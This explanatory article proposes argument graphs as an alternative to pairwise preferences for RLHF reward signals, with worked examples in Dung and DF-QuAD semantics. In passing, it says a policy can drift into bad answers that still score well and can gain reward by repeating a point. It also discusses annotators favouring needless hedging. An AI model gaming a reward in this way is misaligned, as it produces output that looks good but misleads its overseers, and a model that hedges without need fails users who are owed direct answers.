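# Argument graphs as an alternative to pairwise preferences for training AI

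## Pairwise preferences, argument graphs and how one could replace the other

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgements of their answers. Usually, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise preference. The training data includes this choice but mostly leaves out the annotator's reasons. An argument graph would keep those reasons as a set of arguments, drawn as nodes, with arrows showing which arguments attack or support others. The proposal is to compute the training signal from this graph instead of from the choice alone. This appeals to people who oversee AI systems because a model trained only on choices learns whatever best predicts them, which may or may not be what the annotators cared about.

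### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Pairwise preferences became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces RLHF's modern form to a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of an agent playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard procedure for language models in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous a few months later. The procedure starts with a model that can already answer questions in a conversational format, then trains it further in three steps.

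Developers first collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and an annotator picks one. They ask for a choice because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. According to the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators often give more than a choice. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from A far better to B far better, and then reduced the ratings to a binary signal for training. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

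The second step is to fit a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers B to A is

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}$$

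The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each response a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.73, whether the rewards are 4 and 3 or −2 and −3. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability over the dataset. With a gap of 1 in favour of B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked B and 1.31 if the annotator picked A, so the choices to which the model gave a low probability change it most.

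A binary label carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. When the formula gives B a probability of 0.73, the label adds 0.84 bits on average. The reward model can learn why people prefer some answers only by finding what the winners have in common across many such labels.

In the third step the developers train the language model itself, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy $\pi$ towards answers with high scores:

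$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and is accurate for answers like those in its training data. A policy that moves far enough from those answers can produce bad answers that still score well.

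*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the reward can be written in terms of the policy that solves this maximisation, as $\beta \log \left(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the algorithm but not the data, in which each record is still a prompt, a winning response and a losing one.

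### Warfarin and ibuprofen

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen. Combining the two can make bleeding more likely. Answer A is just "yes". Answer B tells the user to avoid ibuprofen, names an alternative and refers them to a pharmacist. The annotator picks B.

The dataset records only that the annotator preferred response B to response A for this prompt. The annotator may have chosen B because it was safer, or because it hedged and they like cautious answers that send people to a professional. The label is the same in both cases, but the two reasons call for quite different chatbots. One would warn people about dangerous drug combinations, while the other would send them to a pharmacist even for a question about throat lozenges. Other comparisons may distinguish the two reasons if the data happen to include hedged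 answers that lost, but nothing in the collection procedure ensures this.

This ambiguity is a common complaint. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, describes binary labels as easy to collect but sparse, and ambiguous between factual, stylistic and safety considerations. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says a single reward has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

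Finer labels only partly help. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that binary labels discard ties and degrees of preference such as "slightly better", and they propose a way to train reward models on graded labels. Graded labels record how strongly the annotator preferred B but not why, since "B is much better" fits the safety explanation and the hedging explanation equally well.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) is a closer precedent, from robotics. It asked people which of two robot behaviours was better and which feature mattered in the difference. In simulation, the robot learned the reward better this way than from comparisons alone, even when the answers about features were noisy. So asking for even a small part of the reason can help. But a robot's reward may have a short list of features for people to choose from, and replies to medical questions have no such list.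 Annotators would need to state the reason in words, and perhaps say how it bears on other reasons.

### The graph for the same choice

An argument graph for the annotator's choice could have one claim and three arguments:

- c: "B is the better reply."
- a1: "B evades the question." This attacks c.
- a2: "A's direct answer is dangerous." This attacks a1.
- a3: "B names a safer alternative." This supports c.

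```
a2 --attacks--> a1 --attacks--> c <--supports-- a3
```

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), a paper on automatically finding support and attack relations in essays, defines support as giving evidence or reasoning that strengthens another statement, and attack as undermining, contradicting or challenging it. Unlike a plain list of pros and cons, an argument graph can also show attacks on attackers. Here a1 is a real objection to B that the annotator considered, and a2 answers it. A rule for computing verdicts then determines whether c stands, given all the arguments.

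Hedging is not among the reasons for B. If anything, it is a fault under a1, but the danger of A's answer outweighs it in this case. The graph also applies to cases the annotator never saw. If a user takes no warfarin and has no other reason to avoid ibuprofen, a2 no longer holds, nothing counters a1, and B could well be the worse reply. A reward model would have to infer that dependence from many separate labels.

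The graph can hold far more information than a label. Its four nodes form twelve ordered pairs, and each pair can be an attack, a support or neither, which comes to about 19 bits before counting the text. The extra information may not all be useful, though. The survey of feedback types analysed HelpSteer3, a public dataset with choices, scores and written comments, to measure how much each helps recover the annotators' aggregated preference. The binary choices already held most of the necessary information, and scores and comments added a modest amount. This suggests that reasons may not make a reward model much better at predicting which answer people like. The result is less relevant to the warfarin problem, where the preference is clear but the reason for it is missing. The comments in the survey's analysis did help explain the size of scores and why annotators disagreed.

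The graph records that someone asserted a2, but its arrows don't show that a2 is true. If the annotator picked B on instinct and made up the reasons afterwards, the graph will look just as orderly, and training will use a reward computed from those made-up reasons.

In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models on a "preference graph", in which the nodes are whole answers rather than arguments and an arrow means that one answer ranks above another. Their method extends DPO to many answers at once and relies on the rule that if B beats A and A beats D, then B should beat D. Like a single comparison, the graph doesn't show why B won.

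### Pairwise preferences among other signals in 2026

Pairwise preferences are now one training signal among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of reward for language models: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. A rubric sets out explicit criteria for the quality of an answer, and a judge model assesses each criterion and combines the results into a single number. Reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

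NVIDIA's open models combine verifiable rewards with RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a primary stage of reinforcement learning based on verifiable rewards, with a separate RLHF stage later to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a successor that mixes the two. NVIDIA sent each training sample to a checker or a reward model depending on the task, then trained several specialist models and distilled them into one. The specialist trained primarily by RLHF was the teacher for 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second.

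Models increasingly make the comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model, meaning a language model that writes out its judgement, compared every pair of answers sampled for each prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check automatically, its developers use rubrics and have the model being trained judge its own answers, with only a small set of human annotations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods are harder to determine because, as Lambert notes, the most complex models come without full details of their training.

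No automatic check can settle whether B is the better reply to the warfarin question, so an argument graph has to compete there with human comparisons, model judges and rubrics. Rubrics are the most similar to argument graphs. Lambert reprints a prompt for writing them in which desirable features add between 1 and 5 points and common pitfalls subtract 1 or 2. In graph terms, the desirable features support the answer and the pitfalls attack it, but no criterion supports or attacks another. A rubric with an item for directness would give A credit for its plain yes, and a separate item for safety would have to outweigh it. Whoever writes the rubric can include the exception in the directness item, if they think of it. In the graph, the exception is a separate argument, a2, which someone can inspect or dispute.

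### Where a graph could enter

An argument graph could be useful at three different points in training, and success at one would not establish success at the others.

People could supply the graph as data. The annotator who picks B would also write a1, a2 and a3 and mark how they connect, or would write an ordinary paragraph from which software extracts the graph. Annotation studies offer evidence on whether people can give such reasons consistently and whether the reasons add anything to the choice. Tests of argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments and their relations, offer evidence on whether the software could extract the graph reliably. Cost is a serious obstacle. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Supplying a graph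 also takes an annotator much more work than clicking on a preferred answer. Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", but adds that written critiques and other richer kinds of feedback have not been used extensively in practice.

A graph could also be used to compute the reward, whether or not it contains human reasons. A language model might write the arguments for and against B, and a fixed mathematical rule would turn the graph into a strength for c, which would replace the reward model's output. This is the most literal replacement for the Bradley-Terry step. The theory of argument graphs can help establish what such a rule guarantees. Tests that compare decisions made through a graph with direct decisions can help show whether using a graph reduces accuracy, and training experiments show what happens when a policy learns from the resulting reward. The reward depends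 heavily on who writes the arguments, since a model that omits a2 will produce a graph that leaves B's evasion unanswered.

The remaining possibility is to give the graph to a judge, human or machine, who still makes the decision. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) contains a small version of this. It prompts a language model to think aloud about how each argument in a debate supports or attacks earlier ones, write those relations down as a graph, and then rank the arguments by strength with the graph in view. For the warfarin question, a judge who knows little about drugs would see a2 next to a1 before choosing. The training record could still be "B over A", so the graph would improve the pairwise preference without replacing it. The relevant evidence comes from experiments in which judges read debates between AI systems or critiques of an answer. Such experiments can present the arguments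 as ordinary text with no explicit graph, in which case a gain in the judges' accuracy would be stronger evidence for the value of the arguments than for the value of mapping the relations between them.

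## How an argument graph produces a verdict

To get a verdict from the warfarin graph, someone has to choose a rule for reading its arrows. Researchers in formal argumentation, the branch of AI that studies these graphs, call such a rule a semantics. Some semantics sort the arguments into accepted and rejected, while others give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Most semantics go back to a framework that Dung based on an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best," in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995).

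### Attack and defence

Dung's framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It has no support relation, so a3 is left out for now. The remaining arguments form a chain in which a2 ("A's direct answer is dangerous") attacks a1 ("B evades the question"), and a1 attacks c ("B is the better reply").

Everything else follows from a few definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
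- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

In the warfarin chain, {a1, c} is not conflict-free, because a1 attacks c. The set {c} is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks a1. The set {a2, c} is admissible, because a2 attacks a1, the only attacker of c, and nothing attacks a2. The only other admissible sets are {a2} and the empty set.

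An extension is a set of arguments that a semantics accepts together, and Dung's semantics differ in which sets qualify:

- The *grounded* extension is the smallest set that contains every argument it defends.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. (The name has nothing to do with pairwise preferences.)
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

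The grounded extension is the easiest to compute. Write $F(S)$ for the set of all arguments that $S$ defends, start from the empty set, and apply $F$ until nothing changes:

$$F(\emptyset) = \{a_2\}, \qquad F(\{a_2\}) = \{a_2, c\}, \qquad F(\{a_2, c\}) = \{a_2, c\}$$

The empty set can defend only arguments that have no attackers, so the first step adds only a2. a2 defends c by attacking a1, so the second step adds c. The next step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a2, c} and the verdict is that B is the better reply. If the annotator had left a2 out, a1 would have no attackers, the process would stop at {a1}, and c would be excluded.

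The set {a2, c} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. This follows from Dung's proof that a graph with no endless chain of attacks has exactly one extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. A finite graph can have an endless chain only if it contains a cycle, so all of these semantics give the same result for a finite graph without cycles.

### Standoffs and cycles

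The simplest cycle is a pair of arguments that attack each other. Dung's example is a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The other is that, because he was a Republican, he was not a pacifist. Each argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. But each also defends itself by attacking the other, so each on its own is both a preferred and a stable extension.

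When there are several extensions, a designer needs a further rule to get a verdict. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* calls an argument credulously acceptable if at least one preferred extension contains it, and sceptically acceptable if all of them do. Both conclusions about Nixon are credulously but not sceptically acceptable.

A further argument can break a standoff. Dung opens with two speakers from warring countries who disagree about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for not recognising the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, and these two arguments attack each other. Then the first speaker says that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. This new argument attacks the reply, and nothing attacks it. If the exchange stops there, the grounded extension now contains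 both of the first speaker's arguments, and the first speaker wins.

A cycle of three is worse:

```
x --attacks--> y --attacks--> z --attacks--> x
```

Any two of these arguments conflict, and none can defend itself alone. For example, z attacks x, and only y can defend x by attacking z, but x attacks y. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, so it is both the grounded extension and the only preferred one. No stable extension exists, because the empty set does not attack the three arguments outside it.

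| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 attacks a1, a1 attacks c | {a2, c} | {a2, c} | {a2, c} |
| x and y attack each other | empty | {x} and {y} | {x} and {y} |
| x attacks y, y attacks z, z attacks x | empty | empty | none |

Dung disagreed with some people who took a missing stable extension as a sign of a bug in the graph. He gave the example of a love triangle in which each person prefers the next. Every possible couple has a member who would rather be with the third person, so no couple is stable. The graph correctly describes a situation that has no solution. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but a developer who needs a reward for every answer still has to decide what reward to give when there is no stable extension.

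### Preferences and values

So far every attack succeeds. But the annotator may think that a1 is a serious complaint and a2 a minor one, and the graph has no way to record this. Amgoud and Cayrol (2013), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, a paper that first appeared in 1998, add a ranking of the arguments. An attack fails if its target ranks strictly above the attacker. Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, where they use the idea to train an agent in a maze, write the attacks that remain as

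$$\mathcal{R}_{\succ} = \mathcal{R} \setminus \{(B, A) \mid A \succ B\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the original list of attacks, $(B, A)$ means that B attacks A, and $A \succ B$ means that A ranks above B. The result is an ordinary Dung graph, so all the definitions above still apply. If the annotator ranks a1 above a2, the attack on a1 disappears, a1 enters the grounded extension, and c is out. The verdict now goes against B, even though the arguments are the same.

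Deleting attacks can lead the semantics to accept conflicting arguments together. One of Amgoud and Cayrol's examples has the same shape as the warfarin chain. If a1 ranks above a2 and c ranks above a1, no attacks remain, and the semantics accepts all three arguments. That may be fine in this case, since a reply can evade the question and still be the better one. It would be a much bigger problem if the arguments were "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin". *An axiomatic account of preference-based argumentation systems* criticises this family of methods for such unintended results. Ties cause a related problem. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) let the more credible of two contradictory pieces of evidence attack the less credible one, and put no attack between equals. Two equally credible pieces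 can then both end up in the grounded extension, where Dung's mutual attack would have kept both out.

Bench-Capon ranks values instead of individual arguments. Each argument promotes some value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. In Bench-Capon's example, one side wants to raise income tax for the sake of equality, and the other objects that society should reward enterprise. Either side can accept that the other's argument is sound and still keep its position, because they rank the two values differently.

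Suppose that in the warfarin graph, a1 promotes directness, while a2 and c promote safety. An audience that ranks safety first accepts a2 and c, because a1's attack on c fails and a2's attack on a1 succeeds. An audience that ranks directness first accepts a1 and a2 and rejects c. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is in the preferred extension under every ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it is in the preferred extension under only some rankings. So a2 is objectively acceptable, and c is only subjectively acceptable. This distinction is useful for training data because it separates verdicts that all annotators should share from verdicts that depend on whose values the developer adopts.

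Values can also resolve cycles. In the cycle of three, suppose x and y promote one value and z promotes another. If z's value ranks higher, y's attack on z fails, so z is in. If it ranks lower, z's attack on x fails, so x is in and defeats y, z's only attacker. Under either ranking, z is acceptable. Bench-Capon shows that, for a given ranking of values, any cycle that involves more than one value has a unique non-empty preferred extension. A cycle whose arguments all promote the same value stays unresolved.

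### Support and numerical strength

None of this uses a3 ("B names a safer alternative"). *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes the two additions that most current systems make to Dung's graphs. The first is a support relation, which gives a bipolar framework, a type of graph that the paper traces to Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex in 2005. The second is a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument, which is the argument's strength taken alone. Adding both gives a quantitative bipolar framework, whose semantics turns each base score into a final strength by counting the argument's attackers and supporters.

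*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) lists methods that compute base scores from votes for and against an argument, from film critics' ratings, or from one user's preferences, sometimes after an arbitrary initial setting. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, suggests using the track record of whoever made the argument. An expert who was right five times out of seven would get about 0.71, or 0.67 after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to keep small samples from counting too much. The warfarin example uses assumed base scores of 0.5 for c, 0.6 for a1, 0.8 for a2 and 0.4 for a3. The 0.5 makes c neutral before any arguments are considered.

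A widely used semantics for such graphs is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, proposed it in 2016 for decisions in fields such as engineering design. It works in two steps. The first combines the final strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of an argument's attackers into a single number, and does the same separately for its supporters:

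$$\Sigma(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

With no attackers or no supporters, the number is 0. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) builds up the same quantity two strengths at a time, as $v_1 + v_2 - v_1 v_2$. Two attackers of strength 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75. The second step moves the base score $v_0$ down or up, depending on whether the combined attack $v^-$ or the combined support $v^+$ is larger:

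$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v^- - v^+) & \text{if } v^- \geq v^+ \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)\,(v^+ - v^-) & \text{if } v^- < v^+ \end{cases}$$

An attack removes a share of an argument's strength, and support adds a share of the difference between that strength and 1.

The calculation starts with the arguments that have no incoming arrows. Both a2 and a3 keep their base scores, 0.8 and 0.4. For a1, the combined attack is 0.8 and there is no support:

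$$\sigma(a_1) = 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.12$$

For c, the attack from a1 is now only 0.12 and the support from a3 is 0.4:

$$\sigma(c) = 0.5 + (1 - 0.5) \times (0.4 - 0.12) = 0.64$$

To get a yes or no from this number, a designer sets a threshold. Han and colleagues count a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5, and by that standard the graph favours B. Without a2, a1 keeps its full 0.6:

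$$\sigma(c) = 0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.40$$

The verdict flips, as it did in Dung's framework, but the two approaches treat an answered objection differently. In Dung's framework, a2 defeats a1 completely, so c needs no further support. Under DF-QuAD, a1 keeps a strength of 0.12 after the rebuttal. If the annotator had left out a3, that remaining strength would lower c to 0.44, and the verdict would go against B even with a2 in place.

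### Other formulas on the same graph

Potyka's quadratic energy semantics takes the same inputs and adds up strengths instead of multiplying. The energy of an argument is the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

$$E = \sum_{\text{supporters}} s_i - \sum_{\text{attackers}} s_i$$

A function $h$ then converts the energy into a share between 0 and 1, and the share moves the base score $w$:

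$$h(x) = \frac{\max(x, 0)^2}{1 + \max(x, 0)^2}, \qquad s = w + (1 - w)\,h(E) - w\,h(-E)$$

Potyka explains the design with a physical metaphor in which attackers push an argument's strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and gravity pulls it back to its base score.

For a1, the energy is −0.8 and $h(0.8)$ is 0.39, so a1 falls from 0.6 to only 0.37. For c, the energy is 0.4 − 0.366 = 0.034. Squaring makes this tiny, so c ends at 0.5006. Without a2, the energy is −0.2 and c ends at 0.48. Removing a2 therefore flips the verdict here as well, but it changes c by only 0.02, compared with 0.24 under DF-QuAD. One reason is that squaring makes small differences much smaller. Another is that a single attacker can at most halve an argument's strength, because $h(1)$ is 0.5, whereas under DF-QuAD an attacker of strength 1 can reduce it to 0.

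Two further semantics show how far the choice can matter. QuAD is DF-QuAD's predecessor, and *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* gives its formula. It works out what the strength would be with the attackers alone and with the supporters alone, and averages the two if both are present. The Euler-based semantics, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim introduced, uses the same energy $E$ as Potyka's but a different final step:

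$$s = 1 - \frac{1 - w^2}{1 + w\,e^{E}}$$

Applied to the warfarin graph with the same base scores, the four formulas give these results:

| Semantics | a1 | c | c without a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| QuAD | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.37 | 0.5006 | 0.48 |
| Euler-based | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the Euler-based semantics rejects c even though a2 is present, and it would do so whatever a2's base score. For c to reach 0.5, a2 would have to weaken a1 to 0.4, the strength of a3, but even an a2 of strength 1 weakens a1 only to 0.48. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) shows that the formula never lowers an argument's strength below the square of its base score. An argument that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.81 against a hundred attackers that also start at 0.9. Under quadratic energy, ten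 such attackers reduce it to about 0.01.

The verdicts are also sensitive to the base scores, more so under some formulas than others. For c to stay at or above 0.5, a2's base score must be at least 0.33 under DF-QuAD and at least 0.71 under quadratic energy. If an annotator rated the danger of A's answer at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the verdict would turn against B under quadratic energy but barely change under DF-QuAD, where c would still be 0.61.

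Rago and colleagues designed DF-QuAD to remove the sudden jumps in strength that QuAD's averaging can cause. For example, QuAD gives a strength of 0 to an argument with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 1. Adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises the result to about 0.25 under QuAD, but only to 0.005 under DF-QuAD. Rago and colleagues say the older behaviour may still suit some applications.

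Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that, under DF-QuAD, one attacker of full strength brings the combined attack to its maximum of 1, so the other attackers have no effect. The same holds for supporters. Under quadratic energy, every additional attacker still has an effect.

### What a verdict means

A verdict in favour of c means that c is acceptable given the arguments in the graph, not that c is true. Dung's test is whether a statement can be "argued successfully against attacking arguments", and the graph includes only the attacks that someone has added. Suppose the user's doctor has already approved a short, supervised course of ibuprofen. An argument a4 that reports this would attack a2. In Dung's framework, a4 defeats a2, so a1 is in again and c is out. Under DF-QuAD, an a4 with a base score of 0.9 would lower a2 to 0.08, restore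 a1 to 0.55 and lower c to 0.42. Without a4, the graph gives the wrong verdict for this user even though it contains no mistake.

In Dung's framework, the verdict also depends only on the relations between arguments, not on their content. If the annotator had written something false in a2, such as "A's answer is in the wrong language", and drawn the same arrow, the grounded extension would be the same. Base scores help only if whoever assigns them checks the facts, because a fluent but false argument with a high score counts for as much as a true one.

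The designer chooses the threshold that turns a final strength, such as DF-QuAD's 0.64, into a verdict. The strength is easy to mistake for a probability, but it doesn't predict anything. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.73 is a prediction that annotators will pick B 73% of the time, and developers can compare it with what annotators do. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), which trains models with DF-QuAD, uses two thresholds and treats everything between them as "uncertain". That seems sensible for a result like the 0.5006 from quadratic energy, which would look the same as 0.95 if the verdict could only be yes or no. If 0.5006 were used directly as a reward, without a threshold, it would barely distinguish B from a neutral reply.

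### The cost of computing a verdict

The grounded extension is quick to compute. Each round of the calculation adds at least one argument or ends the process, so a graph with $n$ arguments needs at most $n + 1$ rounds, and each round only has to check the attacks. Preferred extensions can be much harder to compute, because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional argument. According to Bench-Capon, deciding whether an argument is credulously acceptable is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large graph. Deciding whether a graph has a single preferred extension is about as hard, and sceptical acceptance is harder still. A proposed stable extension is easy to check, but finding one may take a long search. These difficulties come from cycles. In a graph without cycles, the grounded extension is the only extension, so the quick calculation gives the answer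 for all of Dung's semantics.

The numerical semantics also take little compute on graphs without cycles. Potyka shows that a single pass is enough, from the arguments with no incoming arrows up to the claim, and that the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Cycles leave no natural starting point, so the usual approach is to apply the formula to all the arguments repeatedly until the numbers settle, but sometimes they never settle. Potyka's example has two arguments, with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1, each of which attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of the first goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then 0.96, then 0.06, and soon alternates between two values forever. Quadratic energy also fails to settle on this graph.

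In the example, the strengths settle under both semantics if each update moves them only a fraction of the way towards the value the formula gives, instead of all the way. Potyka reports that quadratic energy, computed this way, settled in many random graphs with cycles and thousands of arguments, usually within seconds. In 2018 there was no proof that it always would, but Potyka knew of no counterexample. Making the formula less responsive can guarantee convergence, but then arguments cannot move far from their base scores. For example, one combination that always settles can never change a strength by more than 0.25.

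None of this is likely to be a serious obstacle for training data. The graph an annotator draws for one comparison might have four or ten arguments, and it usually has no cycles. The annotator's time costs far more than the arithmetic. Cycles could matter more if software merges many people's arguments into one large graph.

### Choosing a semantics

Since the warfarin graph favours B under three of the formulas and A under the Euler-based one, the designer's choice of formula can decide which answer the training rewards. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by stating principles that a good formula should satisfy, as Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) did in *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*. Some are hard to dispute, such as the principle that an argument's strength should not depend on its name or on arguments unconnected to it. Potyka's proposal that attack and support should have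 symmetric effects is more contentious. The Euler-based formula breaks this rule, since one supporter of strength 1 raises an argument from 0.5 to 0.68, while one attacker of strength 1 lowers it only to 0.37. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. When a reply could harm someone, a designer might want the opposite asymmetry, with objections counting for more than points in favour.

The methods differ even more clearly in how they treat many weak arguments. Suppose a reply has one strong point in its favour, with a strength of 0.9, and ten small objections with a strength of 0.2 each. If the claim that the reply is good starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD leaves it almost unchanged, at 0.504. Quadratic energy adds up the objections and lowers it to 0.23. A third method, which Potyka also describes, counts only the strongest argument on each side, and combined with DF-QuAD's second step it gives 0.85.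 Calculation can't settle which result is right, because that depends on whether ten minor faults should outweigh one major virtue, and people disagree about that. The choice of method also affects how easy the reward is to manipulate, because a method that adds up strengths can give a model credit for making the same point in ten different ways.

Dung's semantics involve a similar choice about the burden of proof. When two arguments attack each other and no other argument settles the dispute, the grounded extension accepts neither, while credulous acceptance allows either. A developer who wants a chatbot to act only on undisputed claims would choose the grounded extension, but that choice could leave many questions unanswered.

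Researchers who built decision tools with these methods came to a similar view. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues argue that the search for a "universally best" method is ill-posed, and that people who know the field should help compare methods in context. Freedman and colleagues note that different semantics encode different assumptions about how support and attack should interact. In AI training, that would mean asking doctors or pharmacists both for their objections to medical advice and for how those objections should be combined.

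Developers could also choose the semantics whose verdicts most often match the annotators' choices. The annotator picked B, which counts against the Euler-based formula, at least with these base scores. But this method would use pairwise preferences to select the rule that is supposed to replace them. If annotators tend to favour cautious answers for bad reasons, the method would tend to select a semantics that favours cautious answers too.

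## Theory: what comparisons leave out and what arguments can guarantee

The main theoretical complaint against pairwise preferences is that the same record of choices can fit many different reasons and many rules for combining them. Arguments might do better. For debate, which is one way of using arguments, researchers have proved that honest answers win under certain conditions, but those conditions are demanding and an argument graph does not automatically meet them.

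### Guessing the reasons from the choices

One way to find out how much choices reveal is to infer principles from them. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads recorded comparisons and proposes principles that could explain them, such as "prefer the reply that warns of danger". The resulting list, or constitution, is then used to predict choices that the model has not seen. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tried this method and a refined version on three public preference datasets with six language models, and described three open problems.

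Good principles are hard to tell from bad ones. Clifford and colleagues measure a principle's coverage (the share of comparisons it applies to) and its accuracy (the share of those in which it picks the winner). Their refined method discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones, which tends to improve both measures. But it raised the share of unseen choices predicted correctly only from 64.5% to 65.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Quite different lists of principles can also predict choices about equally well. In the warfarin example, a principle about safety and one about hedging would both pick B.

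A list of principles also doesn't specify how to combine them. One can show the whole list to a language model and ask for a verdict, or apply each principle separately and take the majority verdict. With the same principles, these two methods gave the same verdict only 73% of the time, or 78% after refinement. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model fills gaps in the list with its own background preferences, which would mean that some of its accuracy does not come from the list.

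Finally, a principle can mean different things to different models. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. When a single model applied the same principle twice, it picked the same answer 81% of the time, so noise explains much of the disagreement but not all of it. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Stronger models may apply principles more consistently, but they can't recover a distinction that is missing from the recorded choices.

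An argument graph helps most with combining principles, because its arrows and semantics together form an explicit rule. Someone still has to choose that rule, and different formulas produced different verdicts on the warfarin graph. But anyone can see which rule produced a verdict and dispute it. The annotation studies address whether people's written reasons are a better source of principles than their choices.

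### When a reward model overrules everyone

A separate difficulty arises when many people make the choices, because the reward model has to merge them into one score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges methods of merging by axioms, which are basic requirements that a reasonable method should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked the Bradley-Terry method against two of them:

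- *Pareto optimality*: if every voter ranks answer a above answer b, the reward must do so too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking that the reward model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward must produce that ranking.

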